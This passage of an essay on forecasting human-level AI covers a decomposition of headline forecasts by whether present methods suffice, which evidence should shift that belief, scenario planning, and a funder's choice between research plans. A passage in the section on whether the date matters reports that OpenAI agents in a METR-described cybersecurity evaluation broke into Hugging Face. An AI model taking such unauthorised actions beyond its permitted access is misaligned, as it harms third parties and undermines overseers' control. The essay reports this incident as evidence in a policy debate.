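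The same equation run backwards shows what the forecaster must believe:

w = (headline − 11%) / (80% − 11%)

If the headline forecast is 50%, w is 0.57. On these inputs, the forecaster thinks present methods are slightly more likely than not to be enough, though they may never have said so.

No trend measures w. METR can time tasks and Epoch AI can count computations, but neither measurement shows whether the rise will reach human-level AI. Informed people also differ widely on w. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra put a similar probability at about 80% and thought someone else could defend one in three. Those two values of w give 66% and 34%.

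All these inputs are illustrative, and the 11% from the base-rate formula could rise a great deal. If AI made the search for new methods ten times as productive, the formula would give 54%. The forecast would then be 59% with w at 0.2 and 75% with w at 0.8, so the disagreement about present methods would matter much less. A forecaster who expects this speed-up could doubt present methods and still think human-level AI is more likely than not by 2046.

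### Fifty and a hundred years

For longer periods, suppose that if present methods are enough, the chance of human-level AI is 90% by 2076 and 95% by 2126. If they are not enough, the base rates for the same years are 23% and 37%.

| Human-level AI by | If present methods are enough | If they are not | w = 0.2 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2046 | 80% | 11% | 25% | 45% | 66% |
| 2076 | 90% | 23% | 36% | 56% | 77% |
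| 2126 | 95% | 37% | 49% | 66% | 83% |

Forecasts for later dates depend more on the rate of discovery. With w at 0.5, the chance rises by about 21 points between 2046 and 2126, and 13 of those points come from new techniques. Today's trends add little after 2046 because by then they will probably have reached the target or stopped. A forecaster who thinks the missing ideas are very deep might start from a first-year chance of 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100. That lowers the middle column by 4 points for 2046, 9 for 2076 and 14 for 2126.

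The median date is much less stable than the probabilities. The median is 2046 with w at 0.57, about 2059 with w at 0.5 (if the chance rises in a straight line between 2046 and 2076), and after 2126 with w at 0.2. Lowering w from 0.57 to 0.5 reduces the chance by 2046 by only 5 percentage points but moves the median about thirteen years later. Two forecasters whose medians are decades apart may therefore disagree only slightly, so it is better to compare the probabilities they give for the same year.

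### What should change the estimate

New evidence changes w only if it is more likely under one possibility than the other:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if present methods are enough) / (chance of it if they are not)

Suppose w is 0.5, or odds of one to one. Evidence that is three times as likely if present methods are enough as if they are not raises w to 0.75 and the forecast for 2046 to 63%. Equally strong evidence the other way lowers w to 0.25 and the forecast to 28%.

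A lot of striking news fails this test. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the world gradually, over decades, as electricity did, while three of the forecasters behind *AI 2027* expect far more abrupt change. In their joint essay for Asterisk in November 2025, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, both sides said AI would probably soon match human experts on most existing benchmarks. Neither would be much surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. So neither another record benchmark score nor another failed booking should change w much.

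Better signs are ones on which the two possibilities differ:

| Observation | Effect on w | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained on checkable tasks become much better at messy work | Up | Whether developers also trained them on that work |
| Much larger models still fail at tasks unlike their training | Down | Whether computing power really grew |
| Progress continues after developers run out of good public text | Up | Whether the gains extend beyond mathematics and code |
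| A new way of learning proves necessary, and somebody finds it | Down | How soon it works in a full-sized model |
| AI does more than half of AI research | Up a little | Whether research is getting faster |
| Investors stop paying for larger models | None | Whether the models had stopped improving first |

The first row probably matters most. Wiblin reports that the amount of feedback available in a field seems to be the best single predictor of how fast AI improves there. Programming gives feedback in seconds. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, points out that an AI learning to run a café the same way would have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones first (interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, 2026). If models became good café managers without such practice, that would mean skills carry over from work that can be checked, and present methods would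 look much more likely to be enough.

A stall lowers w only if computing power keeps growing during it. Ord thinks that if scaling hasn't produced extremely powerful AI by the early or mid-2030s, the field may need further conceptual breakthroughs. But if money or electricity ran out first, the stall would be a reason to lower the 80%, not w. Demand for AI chips was strong in mid-2026. Wiblin found that the cost of renting a 2022 chip had risen 50% since December, even though newer and better chips were on sale.

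The supply of training data offers a similar test. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that language models will use up the stock of high-quality public text between 2026 and 2032. Developers hope to replace it with text that models generate. Rapid progress for several years after the public text runs out would be evidence that they can.

Finding a missing technique would lower w and bring human-level AI closer. Suppose a laboratory shows in 2029 that models need a new way to learn on the job, and that its own method works. The people who said present methods weren't enough would have been right, but the 11% would no longer apply, because the search it described would be over. So readers should update the two halves of the forecast separately.

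The automation of AI research also doesn't necessarily mean faster progress. Sarma and colleagues warn that if each improvement is harder to find than the last, the field may need automation just to keep up its present pace.

### Acting without a date

Even a careful reader will end up with a wide range of probabilities. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to treat forecasts as scenarios to prepare for, rather than pick the best date and plan around it. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan because it is plausible and would be very serious, without waiting to agree on how likely it is. RAND recommends the same approach to AI, with most attention to the scenarios for which governments have prepared least.

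When to act depends on the problem. Sarma and colleagues want security measures based on what AI can demonstrably do, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it. Governments can wait for visible effects on employment before helping people who lose their jobs, but only if they have already passed the laws and built the retraining programmes, which takes years. Support for research should continue whatever the forecast, because stopping and restarting it is expensive.

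Sarma and colleagues also recommend setting triggers for reassessment, such as AI that can complete software projects of several weeks on its own, or AI that carries out more than half of AI research. The first trigger was close by November 2026, when leading models could do about half of the week-long tasks in tests like METR's. They don't want a trigger to set off an automatic response, because people will dispute whether AI has reached it. AI has already passed professional examinations and beaten tests meant to last for years, but no single result changed policy much.

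A trigger is useful only if the response can be completed before the danger arrives. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it goes from two weeks of human work to a full year in about eighteen months. A government that needs three years to recruit and train people to evaluate AI can't wait until the horizon reaches two weeks to begin. Sarma and colleagues accept that if the boldest company leaders are right, much of what they recommend won't be ready in time. They see this as a reason to start immediately on whatever can be done quickly.

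In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues for planning across the whole range of possible dates. He thinks it is a mistake to argue over "short" versus "long" timelines, because well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident of a narrow range. Most of them also give wide ranges when asked. Ord's own forecast is for AI that could take over the world if its goals were bad and that doubles the pace of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% range runs from three years to a hundred.

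A wide range of possible arrival dates changes which plans are sensible. If such AI arrives in 2028, the current American president and the same companies will probably still be in charge. By 2035, the leading companies may have gone bankrupt, China may make its own advanced chips, and mass unemployment may have made strict regulation popular. Ord concludes that plans for late arrival should rely less on today's politics and technology. A reader who sets w at 0.5 has even more reason than Ord to plan this way, since a third of the probability in that forecast falls more than a century away.

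A forum commenter on *Broad Timelines* objected that Ord's target was too vague to test, because people could argue for years about whether AI "could take over". Ord replied that precise targets have a drawback too. For example, a forecast of when AI could do 99% of remote jobs depends on how hard the last of those jobs are, which matters little to someone who needs to know how long remains to make AI safe. Both have a point, since Ord's target is useful for planning but too vague for anyone to score his forecast fairly.

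### Does the date matter at all?

Narayanan and Kapoor think policy shouldn't depend on an AGI date. In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, they contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which makes a good milestone because an explosion is unmistakable and has immediate effects. They argue that AGI has neither property. Companies would still have to build useful products, retrain staff and reorganise work, which took decades with electricity and computers, so an announcement of AGI would give businesses and governments nothing to act on.

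In their longer essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend research to reduce uncertainty and resilience, meaning a better ability to cope with whatever happens. They oppose drastic measures to contain a superintelligence because they think these would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that a technology's most eager users determine how fast it has effects, and that Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious ones. Hospitals still lacked a good AI tool for detecting sepsis, but 76% of doctors in one study were using ChatGPT for clinical decisions. AI companies have even less reason to wait before using their own models for research. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that rapidly self-improving AI could prove them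 wrong, and they want early warning of it.

An event in July 2026 supports the reply, because AI agents did damage without any business having to adopt them. METR's "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration" (August 2026) describes how OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Because technology spreads slowly and job losses depend on what employers do, an AGI date is a poor basis for a worker-retraining policy. The date still matters when preparing for cyberattacks or for AI that automates its own development, because those dangers can begin inside a laboratory, before the technology has spread.

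Much of the practical advice doesn't depend on which forecast is right. When the joint essay was published, the three *AI 2027* forecasters gave medians of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for AI that can do virtually everything people can, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least fifty years. In the essay, both sides still supported independent audits of leading AI companies, protection for whistleblowers, and governments with enough expertise to follow the technology. They also agreed that current AI shouldn't have autonomous control of critical systems, and that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous.

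### Uncertain does not mean distant

In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander named the common mistake of concluding that everything will be fine because nobody can predict what will happen. He was criticising the economist Tyler Cowen, who had written that nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press and that people should likewise go ahead with AI. Alexander replied that if astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long alien ship approaching, nobody would know what to expect, and that uncertainty would not be reassuring.

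Not knowing when human-level AI will arrive doesn't mean it is a long way off. If nobody can predict a discovery, a confident forecast of "after 2080" is as unjustified as a confident forecast of 2031. Ord compares officials who choose whichever date suits them to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

Alexander's rule of giving any statement a 50% chance under total uncertainty doesn't work for dates. Someone who gave human-level AI a 50% chance by 2036 and a 50% chance by 2046 would be implying that it has no chance of arriving in between. A forecaster needs some view of how the chance grows with time, even a crude one such as a base rate.

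The AI Futures Project uses the early days of COVID-19 to show the harm the mistake can do. In March 2020, Cowen described two groups, one that extrapolated the growth in cases and another that thought a global disaster unlikely because such things rarely happen. The first group was right. The project's members acknowledge that they could have chosen a false alarm instead, such as the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910. They argue that people should weigh the risk in either case and not treat doubt as proof of safety.

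The opposite mistake is to treat "possible soon" as "expected soon". Ord describes a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo in which 2028 was the most likely single year for AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of its arriving by then. He put the chance of its arriving during the current American presidential term at 28%, the next term at 35%, the one after at 13%, and any later time at 24%. Many news outlets had reported *AI 2027* as a firm prediction, and Ord worries that people will dismiss its warnings altogether if 2027 passes quietly.

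The second mistake can also lead people to abandon work that takes time. Ord once thought it was too late to write another book, since a book needs about five years to have an effect. He now gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within five years, so the book would keep about 80% of its expected value. For officials who want a single sentence, Ord suggests saying that leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. With the inputs used here, the claim about 2040 holds only if w is well above 0.5, so an official has reason to ask about it.

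### Ten years of safety research

Suppose a foundation has $100 million for AI safety research. It could spend it all by the end of 2029 on experienced researchers who study today's systems. Or it could spend $10 million a year for ten years, with much of the early money going to training new people and building an institute.

We take the headline forecast of 50% by 2046 at face value and assume that it includes a 15% chance of arrival by the end of 2030. The table gives each plan's value when human-level AI arrives, on a scale where the fast plan scores 100 if arrival is early. The scores are invented, but they reflect the fact that work on today's systems loses value as the technology changes, and that new researchers contribute little in their first few years.

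| Arrival | Chance | Fast plan | Ten-year plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early (by the end of 2030) | 15% | 100 | 25 |
| Middle (2031 to 2046) | 35% | 70 | 150 |
| Late (after 2046, or never) | 50% | 40 | 150 |
| Average, weighted by chance | | 60 | 131 |

The ten-year plan does badly if AI comes early, but its average value is more than twice the other plan's. Its average stays higher when w changes. If early arrival keeps the same share of the chance of arrival by 2046, the ten-year plan averages 141 against 50 when w is 0.2, and 125 against 66 when w is 0.8. The foundation can therefore choose between the plans without settling whether present methods are enough.

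Other beliefs could reverse it. The first commenter on the forum version of Ord's essay argued that most people should work on early arrival, because the danger is greater then and each piece of work makes more difference. At a 15% chance of early arrival, the fast plan would win only if safety work mattered over seven times as much in that case. But the commenter also gave a 50% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within five years. If the foundation put the chance of early arrival at 50%, the work would need to matter only 1.3 times as much. The commenter and Ord disagree mainly about the next five years, so evidence about 2076 wouldn't help resolve their disagreement.

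The foundation can also improve the ten-year plan by deciding in advance when to speed it up. By the end of 2028, the foundation will have spent about $20 million. If one of RAND's triggers has been reached by then, it could spend much of the remaining money sooner and hire experienced people. If that raised the plan's score for early arrival from 25 to 50, the average would rise by only about 4 points, but early arrival is the case where the plan does worst.

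A single foundation doesn't have to cover every case. Ord prefers that people specialise, with some working on the next two years and others building institutions that need ten years, as long as somebody is working on each. The first few million dollars in a neglected area usually achieve more than the last few million in a crowded one, so a funder should also look at what other funders are doing.

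### A checklist for judging a forecast

1. **Event.** What exactly must AI do, at what cost, and who decides that it has happened?
2. **Probabilities.** What chance does the forecaster give for fixed years, and for "never"? When did the forecaster make the estimate?
3. **Conditions.** Does the forecast assume that nobody slows AI down? If so, how likely is that?
4. **Steps.** Which abilities does the target require, and for which of them does nobody have a method?
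5. **Trends.** Is each trend in the same unit as the target, and how long can whatever drives it continue?
6. **Present methods.** What chance does the forecaster give that they are enough? If there is no answer, work it out from the headline.
7. **Discovery.** What base rate covers the other possibility, and does it assume that AI speeds up the search?
8. **Range.** What does the forecast become with w at 0.2 and at 0.8?
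9. **Record.** How did the forecaster's earlier predictions turn out, and who else relies on the same data?
10. **Signs.** Which observation would raise the estimate, and which would lower it? Write both down now.
11. **Decision.** Which choice is best if AI arrives early, in the middle or late? If it is the same one each time, the date doesn't matter.
12. **Review.** What would prompt another look, and would there still be time to act?
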